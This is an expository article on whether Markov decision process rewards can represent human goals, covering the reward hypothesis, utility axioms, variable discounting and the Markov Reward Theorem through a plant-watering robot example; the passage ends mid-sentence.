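# Can Markov Decision Processes Represent Human Goals, and How Can We Test Whether They Do?

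## Markov decision processes and what it means to represent a goal

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a task that involves a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. MDPs came out of operations research in the 1950s and are now the standard way to describe a task in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Designers use the reward to express their goals. Sutton and Barto's *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter of the field's main textbook, gives two examples. Researchers who wanted a robot to learn to walk rewarded it at each time step in proportion to its forward motion, and the natural rewards for a chess program are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. One of the chapter's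 exercises asks students whether the framework is adequate for every goal-directed learning task or whether they can think of clear exceptions, and researchers still disagree about the answer.

### A robot and a plant

Suppose the owner of a household robot wants it to water a plant exactly once a day. On its daily cleaning round, the robot visits the plant in the morning, goes to the hall, returns to the plant in the afternoon, and ends the day in the hall.

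An MDP description of this example begins with the *states*, the situations the agent can be in. For now these are just the robot's two possible locations, plant and hall. The *actions* are what the robot can do in each state: at the plant it can water or pass, and in the hall it can only move on. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action, and here they are all 0 or 1. Finally, a *reward function* assigns a number to each transition, meaning each combination of state, action and next state. This kind of reward is called a *Markov reward* because it depends only on the latest transition. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) calls everything in the MDP except the reward function the *environment*. The owner can choose the reward function but can't change the environment.

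A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, possibly at random. If the states are only locations, a robot following a policy without randomness makes the same choice every time it is at the plant, so it waters at both visits or at neither. A robot that waters at each visit with probability *p* waters exactly once on a fraction 2*p*(1 − *p*) of days, on average. This fraction is largest when *p* is one half, and even then the robot fails its owner on half of days.

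No choice of rewards in this model can express the goal of watering once a day. Let *w* be the reward for watering and *k* the reward for passing. The owner prefers a day with only a morning watering to a day with two waterings. Those days differ only in the afternoon, so *k* must exceed *w*. But the owner also prefers the morning watering to none at all, and those days differ only in the morning, so *w* must exceed *k*. No values of *w* and *k* satisfy both conditions.

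The trouble comes from the Markov assumption that, given the present state and action, earlier events make no difference to what happens next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. The robot's location meets this requirement for movement, since where the robot goes next depends only on where it is, but it leaves out the one fact about the past that matters to the owner.

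We can add one bit to the state, "watered today", which is off each morning and turns on when the robot waters. The right policy is then to water if the bit is off and pass if it is on. The reward could be +1 for watering with the bit off, −1 for watering with it on, and 0 for everything else. The textbook allows such additions, since part of a state can be a memory of past sensations, but it gives no method for finding them and calls the choice of representation "more art than science". A plain-language account by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) gives an example with the same structure, in which a designer wants a robot to go all the way round a grid, clockwise or counterclockwise. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position does not record that.

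### Return, value and occupancy

An agent rarely gets to maximise one reward at a time, since an action that pays now can spoil what comes later. The quantity that counts is the *return*, the sum of the rewards along a *history* (the sequence of states and actions, also known as a trajectory). Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

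At γ = 0.9, the reward for the robot's morning visit counts in full, and the reward for the afternoon visit, two steps later, is multiplied by 0.81. Discounting can also keep the total reward finite in a task that never ends. A reward of 1 at every step would otherwise add up to infinity, but with γ = 0.9 it adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and later rewards get more weight as γ approaches 1.

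The *value* of a policy is its expected return from the start state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) notes that in the usual discounted setting with no fixed end, every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time. This simplifies computation, but it also makes goals that require memory or randomness beyond what the states supply awkward to express with a Markov reward.

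Much of the mathematics on what rewards can express depends on a second way to compute a policy's value. Instead of following the robot through its day, this method counts how often the policy is expected to make each transition, discounting each occurrence according to when it happens. The resulting list of numbers is the policy's *occupancy measure*. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a close relative, the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state or state-action pair. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the occupancy measure as a vector η with one entry for every combination of state, action and next state. The policy's value is η · *R*, the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that transition. η does not depend on the reward, and for a fixed reward, value is linear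 in η.

Two transitions are enough to see what this implies. Go back to the model with locations only, and look at watering (reward *w*) and passing (reward *k*). The step through the hall has the same count under every policy, so its reward can be 0. A robot that always waters has occupancy (1.81, 0), that is, 1 for the morning and 0.81 for the afternoon. A robot that never waters has (0, 1.81). One that waters with probability *p* has (1.81*p*, 1.81(1 − *p*)), and its value is

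1.81*p* · *w* + 1.81(1 − *p*) · *k*.

This is a straight line when plotted against *p*, whereas the owner's satisfaction, 2*p*(1 − *p*), peaks at *p* = 1/2. A straight line is either flat or highest at one of its ends, so no choice of *w* and *k* ranks the coin-flipping robot above both of the others, even though it is the only one of the three that ever does what the owner asked.

*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) extends the definition of occupancy to policies that remember, as long as they reset their memory at the start of each history. A robot that uses its own memory of the morning to skip the afternoon has occupancy (1, 0.81), so it earns *w* + 0.81*k*. If *w* is larger than *k*, always watering earns more; if *k* is larger, never watering earns more; if they are equal, all policies earn the same. In this example, the robot's own memory doesn't help it earn more unless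 the reward can depend on the same facts.

A reward can also depend on the next state, which matters when the transition probabilities change. Suppose the robot has the "watered today" bit but its valve sticks one time in ten, so the action "water" turns the bit on with probability 0.9. The owner could give a reward of 1 whenever the bit turns on, or a reward of 0.9 for every attempt made while the bit is off. Every policy has the same value under both. If the valve is then repaired so that it never sticks, the same attempt gets 1 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that such rewards are equivalent only for a particular set of transition probabilities. A claim that a reward fits a goal should therefore specify the environment.

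### Three meanings of "represent"

When researchers ask whether a reward can represent a goal, they may be asking whether it makes the right policy optimal, ranks all policies correctly, or ranks histories correctly. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing these questions.

Making one policy optimal is a very weak requirement. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can do this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, which makes the question "rather trivial". The reward can be +1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy then collects every +1, so no other policy can earn more.

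Ranking all policies is harder, as the robot with its extra bit shows. Suppose its owner has lost plants to root rot and thinks two waterings are worse than none. The table gives the return for each possible day at γ = 0.9, under two penalty sizes for a second watering.

| What the robot does | Return, penalty of 1 | Return, penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Waters in the morning only | 1 | 1 |
| Waters in the afternoon only | 0.81 | 0.81 |
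| Never waters | 0 | 0 |
| Waters at both visits | 0.19 | −0.62 |

Under either penalty, the optimal policy is to water at the first visit and then stop, which is what the owner wants. But with a penalty of 1, the reward ranks drowning the plant above leaving it dry, while the owner thinks drowning it is worse.

The robot often will not end up with the optimal policy. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Training usually stops at a policy that is good but not optimal. Skalse and Abate therefore argue that a reward must also rank the imperfect policies correctly, because the designer will get one of them. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a standard textbook grid that contains a goal square and a fire. A task description that gives only the best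 route does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

A reward that ranks policies correctly can still rank histories incorrectly. With the penalty at 2, the reward puts the deterministic policies in the owner's order, but it gives 1 for a morning watering and 0.81 for an afternoon one, even though this owner does not care about the hour. The policy ranking did not reveal this error because none of those policies waters only in the afternoon. The owner can fix it by dropping discounting, which is harmless in a day of fixed length, or by adding a penalty of about 0.235 for passing a plant the robot has already watered, which brings both histories to 0.81.

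A reward function that ranks histories correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Without a discount, one watering beats none and none beats two, whether the penalty is 2 or 5. A robot that flips a coin at each visit to decide whether to water will water once on half of all days, never on a quarter and twice on a quarter. Its value is 0.25 with the smaller penalty and −0.5 with the larger one, so it ranks above a robot that never waters in the first case and below it in the second. The order of histories does not determine how much risk of root rot the owner would accept.

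Abel and colleagues study all three demands, but they widen the first from a single right policy to a set of acceptable ones, and they allow partial rankings, so the owner may leave some pairs uncompared. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) begins with preferences over probability distributions of histories, which do cover risk. It defines goals without reference to an environment and introduces the environment later, as a limit on which histories a policy can bring about. In what follows, a reward *expresses* a goal in a given environment if it ranks policies or histories exactly as the goal does.

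### Three ways to get it wrong

If a robot maximises its reward and the owner is unhappy, there are at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

A model may have no reward that fits the goal, as with the robot whose state is only its location. Anyone with the day's full history could count the waterings, but no Markov reward in that model adds up to the right total. This is a mathematical fact about the goal and the model, so a designer can in principle prove it before building anything.

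A person may also state the wrong reward when a fitting one exists. If the owner gives the robot +1 for every watering, the return is 1.81 for a soaked plant and 1 for a healthy one, even though a suitable reward was available once the state had its extra bit. In the textbook's cautionary example, a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces finds ways to capture them while losing the game. The textbook's maze exercise shows a subtler case, in which a designer gives a robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and the robot stops improving. Every policy that eventually escapes has a return of exactly 1, so the reward does not favor the quick escape the designer presumably wanted. Mathematics can show what a stated reward leads to, but finding out that the person meant something else requires some contact with them.

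The remaining possibility is that the states omit something the person cares about. Suppose a housemate sometimes waters the plant. The bit "watered today" records only the robot's own watering, so no function of the robot's history can reveal that the soil is already wet. Abel and colleagues allow for this, noting that a designer may know far more about the task than the agent can perceive or represent. Bowling and colleagues give the designer a separate stream of observations, possibly richer than the agent's, from which to calculate the reward. The owner can then withhold reward on days when the housemate waters, but the robot still can't identify those days when it decides whether to water. This is probably the hardest of the three possibilities to notice by examining only the model, because the robot can overwater the plant even if the reward ranks every history in the model correctly.

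### The reward hypothesis

The use of reward to express goals rests on a conjecture called the *reward hypothesis*. It is usually stated as the claim that every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives over time, where the signal is the reward and a scalar is a single number. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to 2004 and, like most authors, credits the computer scientist Richard Sutton. However, Sutton and Barto, in their 2018 edition, attribute the suggestion to a personal communication from Michael Littman, also a computer scientist. According to Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, the hypothesis was originally meant to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done before it.

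The sentence is mathematically incomplete. It does not define what a goal is, it does not require the reward to be Markov, and "well thought of" could refer to any of the three meanings of "represent". Whether people believe the sentence depends largely on how they fill in these gaps.

Four views have emerged. Bowling and colleagues are the main source for the view that reward can express every consistent goal, meaning one that obeys a short list of axioms. Skalse and Abate argue that a scalar Markov reward mostly cannot express quite ordinary goals, such as balancing several objectives or avoiding risk. Other researchers accept this limitation and try to overcome it by adding memory, an automaton or temporal logic to the model. The "watered today" bit is about the smallest possible case of such memory. The last view is that human goals are structured representations that people combine with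 one another and with what they know, rather than orderings of behaviour. Abel and Ho (2026) develop this idea in *The syntax and semantics of goals* by treating reward as a notation whose meaning lies in preferences over behaviour.

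## The view that reward can express every consistent goal

The reward hypothesis holds that numerical rewards can represent every goal. These rewards track whatever someone wants, so supporters of the hypothesis need not believe that people or machines seek pleasure. Taha summarises a 2023 discussion between Richard Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas that gives the example of an athlete who endures painful training for a later achievement, where the reward lies in the achievement. Bowling and colleagues, in a paper last revised in December 2026, prove that a Markov reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal satisfies five axioms.

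The computer scientist John McCarthy described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues point out that if he is right, and if reward can express all goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Abel and colleagues count this hypothesis about reward among three "dogmas" that have shaped the field.

### Goals as preferences over lotteries

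Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions over finite histories. Decision theorists call such a distribution a *lottery*. A ≿ B means lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, A ≻ B means A is better, and A ∼ B means the two are equally good.

A preference over lotteries determines how much risk of root rot the plant's owner would accept, which an order of histories does not. The preference has to cover every lottery, including any that the environment can't produce.

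Bowling and colleagues extend preferences from histories to policies by comparing the lotteries that policies produce in a given environment after *n* steps. The owner weakly prefers one policy to another if, from some *n* onwards, the first policy's lottery is always at least as good as the second's. Early steps can go badly without affecting the comparison, so the rule also works for tasks that never end. A policy with a higher average reward per step will eventually have the larger total. Bowling and colleagues say this is only one simple way to handle endless tasks.

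### The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the expected value of some number assigned to each outcome exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms.

*Completeness* requires that for every pair, A ≿ B, B ≿ A, or both. An owner who is equally happy with a morning and an afternoon watering satisfies it, because indifference means that both hold. Someone who has no idea how to weigh justice against mercy violates it. Robert Aumann, among others, has developed versions of the theory without this axiom.

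*Transitivity* rules out cycles. If A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C, so an owner who prefers one watering to none and none to two must also prefer one watering to two.

*Independence* concerns what happens when the same third possibility is mixed into two lotteries. For every C and every probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1,

A ≿ B if and only if *p*A + (1 − *p*)C ≿ *p*B + (1 − *p*)C.

Suppose that on 30% of days a power cut keeps the robot in its dock, whichever program it is running. An owner who prefers program A to program B on ordinary days must then prefer A overall, because the programs do the same thing on the other days. This axiom drew much of the early scepticism about the theory. Bowling and colleagues defend it through a weaker principle it implies, which they call sequential consistency. Under this principle, if A is the better way to continue after some history *h*, then replacing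 a worse continuation with A improves any plan that might lead to *h*. Someone who rejects this would want one thing while *h* is only possible and another once it has happened, which is harder to defend than simply disliking the formula above.

*Continuity* requires that if A ≿ B ≿ C, some probability *p* makes the gamble *p*A + (1 − *p*)C exactly as good as B. Let A be one watering, B none and C two. Without discounting, a penalty of 2 for the second watering means the owner considers a dry plant as good as a gamble with equal chances of one watering and two. With a penalty of 5, the owner needs at least an 80% chance of one watering to accept the gamble.

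Some people would refuse to name a break-even point for certain outcomes. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences with an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. No *p* below 1 gives a break-even point, so continuity fails. If the other three axioms hold, a utility still exists, but it is a list of numbers compared in order of priority, the way a dictionary compares words letter by letter. Continuity is therefore the axiom that reduces the reward to a single number.

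The *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* states that preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that

A ≿ B if and only if *u*(A) ≥ *u*(B),

and the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of the histories in it. Anyone can build *u* from choices. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, and give everything else its break-even probability. A dry plant gets 0.5 from the first owner above and 0.8 from the second. Only the scale is arbitrary: multiplying all utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves every preference as it was. The theorem does not require the owner to have any numbers in mind, since all the information comes from choices between gambles.

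### A reward with a perfect memory

The four axioms are already enough to get a reward. Write *h*·*t* for a history *h* followed by one more transition *t*, and ε for the empty history, and set *u*(ε) = 0. Then let the reward for *t* after *h* be the change in utility that it brings about:

*r*(*t*; *h*) = *u*(*h*·*t*) − *u*(*h*).

Adding these rewards along a history cancels everything except the final utility. For three transitions, the sum is *u*(*t*₁) + [*u*(*t*₁*t*₂) − *u*(*t*₁)] + [*u*(*t*₁*t*₂*t*₃) − *u*(*t*₁*t*₂)] = *u*(*t*₁*t*₂*t*₃). Maximising expected total reward is therefore the same as maximising expected utility. If the hypothesis allows reward to depend on the whole history so far, it holds for every goal that obeys the four axioms.

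However, this reward can depend on the whole history *h*. With utilities of 1 for one watering and −1 for two, watering earns +1 if the robot has not yet watered and −2 if it has. The owner's goal needs only one bit of memory, but the four axioms don't guarantee such a short summary. They allow an unrelated utility for every history, and with ten possible transitions there are 10²⁰ histories of length 20. An agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward, and so may an outside observer who is supposed to supply it. The agent's best policy could also depend on the whole history.

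A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition, so representing preferences with one requires a further restriction on how those preferences relate over time. Researchers found the right restriction in three steps.

### Discounts that vary

The usual MDP objective adds up rewards with a constant discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives a small example in which rationality does not require the discount to be constant.

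An agent walks forever along a cliff that has a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Pitis assigns these utilities:

| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| From the middle path, jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| From the high path, jump to the middle and then the low path at once | 70 |
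| Take one step on the middle path, then jump to the low path | 70 |
| Take one step on the high path, then jump down twice | 60 |

No constant discount γ below 1 can reproduce these values, although nothing about them looks irrational. The low path is the best place to be, jumping carries a penalty, and an agent that is going to jump should do it soon. The last row requires 60 = *R*(high) + 70γ, where *R*(high) is the reward for a step on the high path, and the row above it requires 70 = *R*(middle) + 80γ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *R*(middle) − *R*(high) = 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. So a step on the middle path must have a higher reward than a step on the high path, and staying in the middle forever must be worth more than staying high forever. At γ = 0.9, staying in the middle is worth −20 and staying high is worth −30, when they should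 be worth 0 and 50.

The problem disappears if the discount can depend on the state and action. Suppose a step on the high path earns 25 and multiplies all later reward by 0.5, a step on the middle path earns 0 with a multiplier of 0.875, and a step on the low path earns 10 with a multiplier of 0.9. Staying high forever is then worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, staying low forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, and delaying the jumps by one step on the high path gives 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60. With suitable rewards for the jumps, this setup reproduces every value in the table.

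Pitis derives this form from seven axioms. Four are versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to pairs of a starting state and a policy. The other three require the agent to be indifferent between policies that would produce identical behavior, to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it acts, and to care less and less about what it does in the very distant future. Together, the seven axioms imply that every action has its own reward and its own multiplier, which can differ between actions.

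Pitis proves that for any constant discount below 1, exactly one reward function gives the correct utility to both the optimal policy and any single deviation from it. But that reward function can put good policies that are further from the optimum in the wrong order, as happens with the cliff paths. A learning agent is likely to end up with one of these policies.

### Preferences that ignore the past

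Pitis admits that it would be hard to ask anyone for preferences between a state with one complete policy and another state with another. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, went back to lotteries over finite histories and added a single axiom to the original four. *Memorylessness* says that a shared past makes no difference to a comparison of futures. If two lotteries A and B start where history *h* ends, then

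*h*·A ≿ *h*·B if and only if A ≿ B.

The proof that follows is short. Fix a transition *t*. By the axiom, putting *t* in front of every lottery leaves their order unchanged, so *u*(*t*·A) and *u*(A) are two utility functions for the same preferences. The utility theorem says that two such functions can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Calling the constant *r*(*t*) and the multiplier *m*(*t*) gives

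*u*(*t*·A) = *r*(*t*) + *m*(*t*)*u*(A).

Two numbers for each transition now replace one number for each history, which leaves far fewer numbers to specify. But a transition can also increase or decrease how much everything after it counts, so the result is not a plain sum of rewards, even though the agent has no interest in the past.

Memorylessness allows two choices that are each better on their own to be worse together. Suppose a journey has two legs, each with a scenic and a direct route. On the first leg, the scenic route earns 1 but reduces all later rewards to a tenth of their value, perhaps because the traveller arrives exhausted. The direct route earns 0 and leaves later rewards unchanged. On the second leg, the scenic route is worth 10 and the direct route 5. The scenic route is better on each leg taken by itself, but taking it twice gives 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, while taking the direct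 route twice gives 5.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule this out with a stronger axiom, *additivity*, which requires that preferences stay the same when one swaps the past in only one branch of a lottery. This means that if some parts of a history are fixed and others are still open, each open part can be optimised separately. The multipliers then all equal 1, and utility is the plain sum of rewards. So for an undiscounted sum of rewards to express a goal, the goal must satisfy additivity as well as the requirement that the past should not matter.

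### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues found one axiom with an adjustable parameter that covers most of these cases. It relies on choices between lotteries, which can reveal how strong a preference is. If an owner prefers A to B by exactly as much as C to D, then the utilities satisfy *u*(A) − *u*(B) = *u*(C) − *u*(D), which rearranges to *u*(A) + *u*(D) = *u*(B) + *u*(C). The owner must then be indifferent between a fair coin that yields A or D and a fair coin that yields B or C. If one margin is a fraction of the other, the owner is indifferent when both coins have the same, suitably chosen bias.

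Now compare the margin between A and B with the margin between *t*·A and *t*·B, the same two lotteries with *t* in front. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires that for each transition *t* there is a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1 such that the following holds for all A and B, with *p* standing for 1/(1 + γ(*t*)):

*p*(*t*·A) + (1 − *p*)B ∼ *p*(*t*·B) + (1 − *p*)A.

In words, putting *t* first multiplies every difference in utility by the same factor, γ(*t*). For example, if γ(*t*) = 1, a fair coin will decide between A and B, and a delay *t* must come before one of them, then an owner who satisfies the axiom does not mind which outcome is delayed, even if A is far better than B.

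The *Markov Reward Theorem* states that a preference relation obeys the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if it has a utility function with *u*(ε) = 0 and

*u*(*t*·*h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*),

where *r* and γ depend only on the transition *t*. To get the formula from the axioms, let B be the empty history, take utilities on both sides of the indifference and multiply through by 1 + γ(*t*). The term with *u*(ε) vanishes, which leaves *u*(*t*·A) = *u*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(A), and *u*(*t*) is the reward. In the other direction, the 2023 version of the paper checked the fifth axiom only for pairs of single histories. The 2026 revision extends the argument to lotteries.

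Applied repeatedly, the formula turns into a return with a variable discount:

*u*(*t*₁*t*₂*t*₃) = *r*(*t*₁) + γ(*t*₁)*r*(*t*₂) + γ(*t*₁)γ(*t*₂)*r*(*t*₃).

A constant γ below 1 gives the usual discounted return. If γ is 1 everywhere, the rewards add up without discounting. A γ of 0 marks the end of an episode, since nothing afterwards counts. The goal, not the designer, determines γ, and it also determines *r* up to a positive scale factor.

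### Recovering the reward and the discount

The theorem also tells a designer how to find both functions from a person's choices:

*r*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) and γ(*t*) = [*u*(*t*·A) − *u*(*t*·B)] / [*u*(A) − *u*(B)],

for any A and B that differ in utility. Say the robot can recharge before it goes to the plant, and the designer wants the reward and discount for recharging. Give a utility of 1 to watering a dry plant and −1 to watering a wet one. For each history in the table, the designer asks what chance of the good outcome, with the bad one otherwise, would be exactly as good. A break-even chance of *p* corresponds to a utility of 2*p* − 1.

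| History | Break-even chance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 50% | 0 |
| Recharge | 45% | −0.1 |
| Recharge, then water a dry plant | 85% | 0.7 |
| Recharge, then water a wet plant | 5% | −0.9 |

The reward for recharging is the utility of recharging alone, −0.1. The discount γ is the ratio of the utility gap between two histories, A and B, when a recharge comes first to the gap without it. If A is watering a dry plant and B is the empty history, the gap is 0.7 − (−0.1) = 0.8 with the recharge and 1 without it, so γ = 0.8. If B is watering a wet plant instead, the ratio is (0.7 + 0.9)/(1 + 1), which is also 0.8.

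The fifth axiom requires this agreement, but an owner's answers can violate it. If the owner had named 20% in the last row, the utility there would be −0.6 and the second calculation would give 0.65. No single discount for recharging would then fit this owner's preferences, even though each answer is sensible by itself and the answers violate none of the four older axioms.

Bowling and colleagues automate the procedure with an algorithm that needs preferences only over lotteries of single transitions and of each transition repeated twice. It sorts these histories, searches for their break-even points, and computes γ(*t*) as *u*(*t*·*t*)/*u*(*t*) − 1. Recharging twice has a utility of −0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = −0.18, so its discount is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, as before. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible transitions. This formula divides by zero for any transition with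 no reward of its own, so the designer must return to the ratio of differences for those transitions. The algorithm also assumes that the preferences obey all five axioms. Given the preferences of the owner who said 20%, it would still return a reward and a discount, without any warning that they misstate the goal.

### How the new axiom relates to the old ones

Given the other four axioms, temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to additivity when γ is fixed at 1. When γ can be any positive number, it is equivalent to memorylessness. This one axiom therefore covers both conditions. Bowling and colleagues also apply it to histories of observations and actions in any environment, whereas Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assumed that the environment is Markov.

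Bowling and colleagues state the equivalence with memorylessness for multipliers of zero or more, but their proof assumes a positive multiplier, and the equivalence fails at zero. If *t* ends the episode, then *t*·A and *t*·B are equally good even when A is better than B, which memorylessness as first written does not allow. Shakerinava and colleagues later fixed the original axiom by allowing transitions after which nothing matters.

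The theorem also caps γ at 1, which the earlier results do not. An owner for whom everything counts double after a certain event satisfies memorylessness with a multiplier of 2, but falls outside the theorem. The economists Meyer and Epstein had argued for a cap, saying that repeating a transition with a multiplier above 1 would make utility grow without limit. Pitis replies that endless repetition may be impossible. In one variant of the cliff example, a step on the high path has a multiplier of 1.2, but half the time the agent trips and slides down to the middle path, from which it jumps to the low one. The utility of trying to stay high solves *U* = 25 + 1.2(0.5*U* + 0.5 × 80), which gives a finite value of 182.5. The cap looks to me more like a convention about what should count as discounting than a requirement of rationality.

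### Who sees what

Whether a goal satisfies the fifth axiom also depends on what the history includes, even when the owner's wishes stay the same. In the watering example, watering twice has a utility of −1, watering once has a utility of 1, and not watering has a utility of 0. If the robot observes only its location, the goal fails the axiom. The gap between watering and not watering is 1 − 0 = 1 before the first watering and −1 − 1 = −2 after it. The ratio of the second gap to the first is −2, which no γ between 0 and 1 can match. (Bowling and colleagues trace one of the two-state counterexamples of Abel and colleagues to the same axiom.) If the observations also include the "watered today" bit, watering with the bit off and watering with the bit on are different transitions, so rewards of +1 and −2 with γ = 1 express the goal.

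So it matters whose observations the histories record. Bowling and colleagues speak of *subjective goals* when the preferences concern the agent's own stream of observations. The agent can then compute the reward itself or receive it as part of what it observes. With *objective goals*, the preferences belong to a designer with a separate stream of observations, who computes the reward and sends it to the agent. The designer may see the soil, the housemate or the agent's actions. The theorem still applies, with the designer's observations in place of the agent's.

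Bowling and colleagues have the designer send rewards that are already discounted, so the agent only has to add them up, though the designer could instead send the reward and the discount separately. In the recharging example, a robot that goes straight to a dry plant receives 1 for watering it. A robot that recharges first receives −0.1 and then 0.8. Because the reward for watering depends on what the robot did before, the designer has to keep a running product of the discounts, and the rewards may not look Markov to the agent.

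The case for reward is considerably stronger for objective goals. Many goals that seem impossible to express from the agent's perspective can be expressed once the designer's record includes the right facts, and that record may contain a small automaton that tracks events. However, the theorem guarantees only a reward signal that ranks policies as the designer does. The agent may still lack the information it needs to follow a good policy.

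### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem by Bowling and colleagues gives the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They say explicitly that they neither affirm nor refute the hypothesis itself. Anyone who thinks reward cannot express some goal can now be asked which axiom the goal breaks, or which assumption about policies and histories they reject. A defender of reward can answer that a goal that breaks an axiom is incoherent.

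That answer is much better for the first four axioms than for the fifth. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is odd, but wanting a plant watered once is not, even though this goal breaks the fifth axiom whenever the history leaves out the first watering. Whether a goal is "consistent" in the strong sense that the theorem needs therefore depends partly on what the history records. Pitis proposes a general solution: treat two histories as the same state only if they end in the same place and leave the agent with the same preferences about what to do next. Preferences over the future then never depend on anything outside the state. But the number of such states can be uncountably infinite even when the original environment had only a few, so an actual machine may not be able to use this construction.

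The axioms also require preferences over histories that could never occur. In the version with the extra bit, the robot cannot water twice in one day with the bit off both times, because the first watering turns it on. The owner must still rank that history, and with the rewards above its utility has to be 2, twice that of the outcome the owner wants. The ranking does no harm, because no policy can produce that history, but it is hard to call the ranking part of the owner's goal. Pitis makes a similar complaint about asking a chess program to evaluate a game in which the same pawn move repeats forever.

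Abel and Ho add that one must also choose how to get from preferences over histories to preferences over policies. One natural choice is to prefer the policy whose outcomes are eventually always better, and they suspect there are many others. They point to work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on goals such as keeping a running total within a given range, for which the agent keeps extra information about the total so far.

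The theorem does not establish whether people's goals satisfy its axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are often irrational by distinguishing expressing a goal from behaving well in pursuit of it. This answers evidence that people make poor choices, but it is a weaker defense if their goals, as they would describe them after some thought, are incomplete or change with the wording of a question. Psychologists have documented considerable evidence suggesting that this happens. The theorem does not cover such goals, because it assumes that people can express all their goals rationally.

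## Tasks that no Markov reward can single out, and an algorithm that detects them

Skalse and Abate call the axioms for reward "difficult to use in practice". To check them, a designer would need preferences over every lottery of histories, but most designers start with something simpler, such as a set of behaviors they would accept. In 2021, Abel and colleagues proved that some such sets match no Markov reward, and gave an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

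### Alice, Bob and three kinds of task

The 2021 paper uses a thought experiment in which Alice, a designer, has a task in mind, and Bob, a learning agent, will maximise whatever reward she gives him. The task is separate from the reward Alice uses to convey it, so one can ask which tasks a reward can convey. Alice may define her task in any of three ways.

To define a *set of acceptable policies*, she sorts the deterministic policies into good and bad. A reward expresses the set if every good policy is optimal and every bad one has a lower value. In a looser version, the good policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every bad one.

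With a *partial order on policies*, she can make finer distinctions, for example among excellent, passable and dangerous policies, and can leave some pairs uncompared.

A *partial order on histories* compares sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. It suits a task such as reaching a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a nearer subgoal within twenty.

Alice can't change the environment, which here includes the discount factor. Her reward must be Markov, and policies are compared by their value from the start state. Abel and colleagues don't consider whether the reward helps Bob learn quickly.

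### Watering once a day, with a clock

When the robot's state was only its location, no reward could express the goal of watering the plant once a day. To see whether a clock would help, we can leave out the trip through the hall and have the state record only whether it is morning or afternoon. The process then alternates between these two states whatever the robot does. The four deterministic policies are to water in the morning only, in the afternoon only, both times, or never, and the owner accepts the two that water once. This example has the same structure as the main counterexample in the 2021 paper, where the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states.

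The table gives the occupancy measures, with a discount of 0.9 from one visit to the next.

| Policy | Morning, water | Morning, pass | Afternoon, water | Afternoon, pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only (good) | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Afternoon only (good) | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Both visits (bad) | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Neither visit (bad) | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |

The two good rows add up to (5.26, 5.26, 4.74, 4.74), and so do the two bad rows. Value is linear in occupancy, so for every choice of rewards

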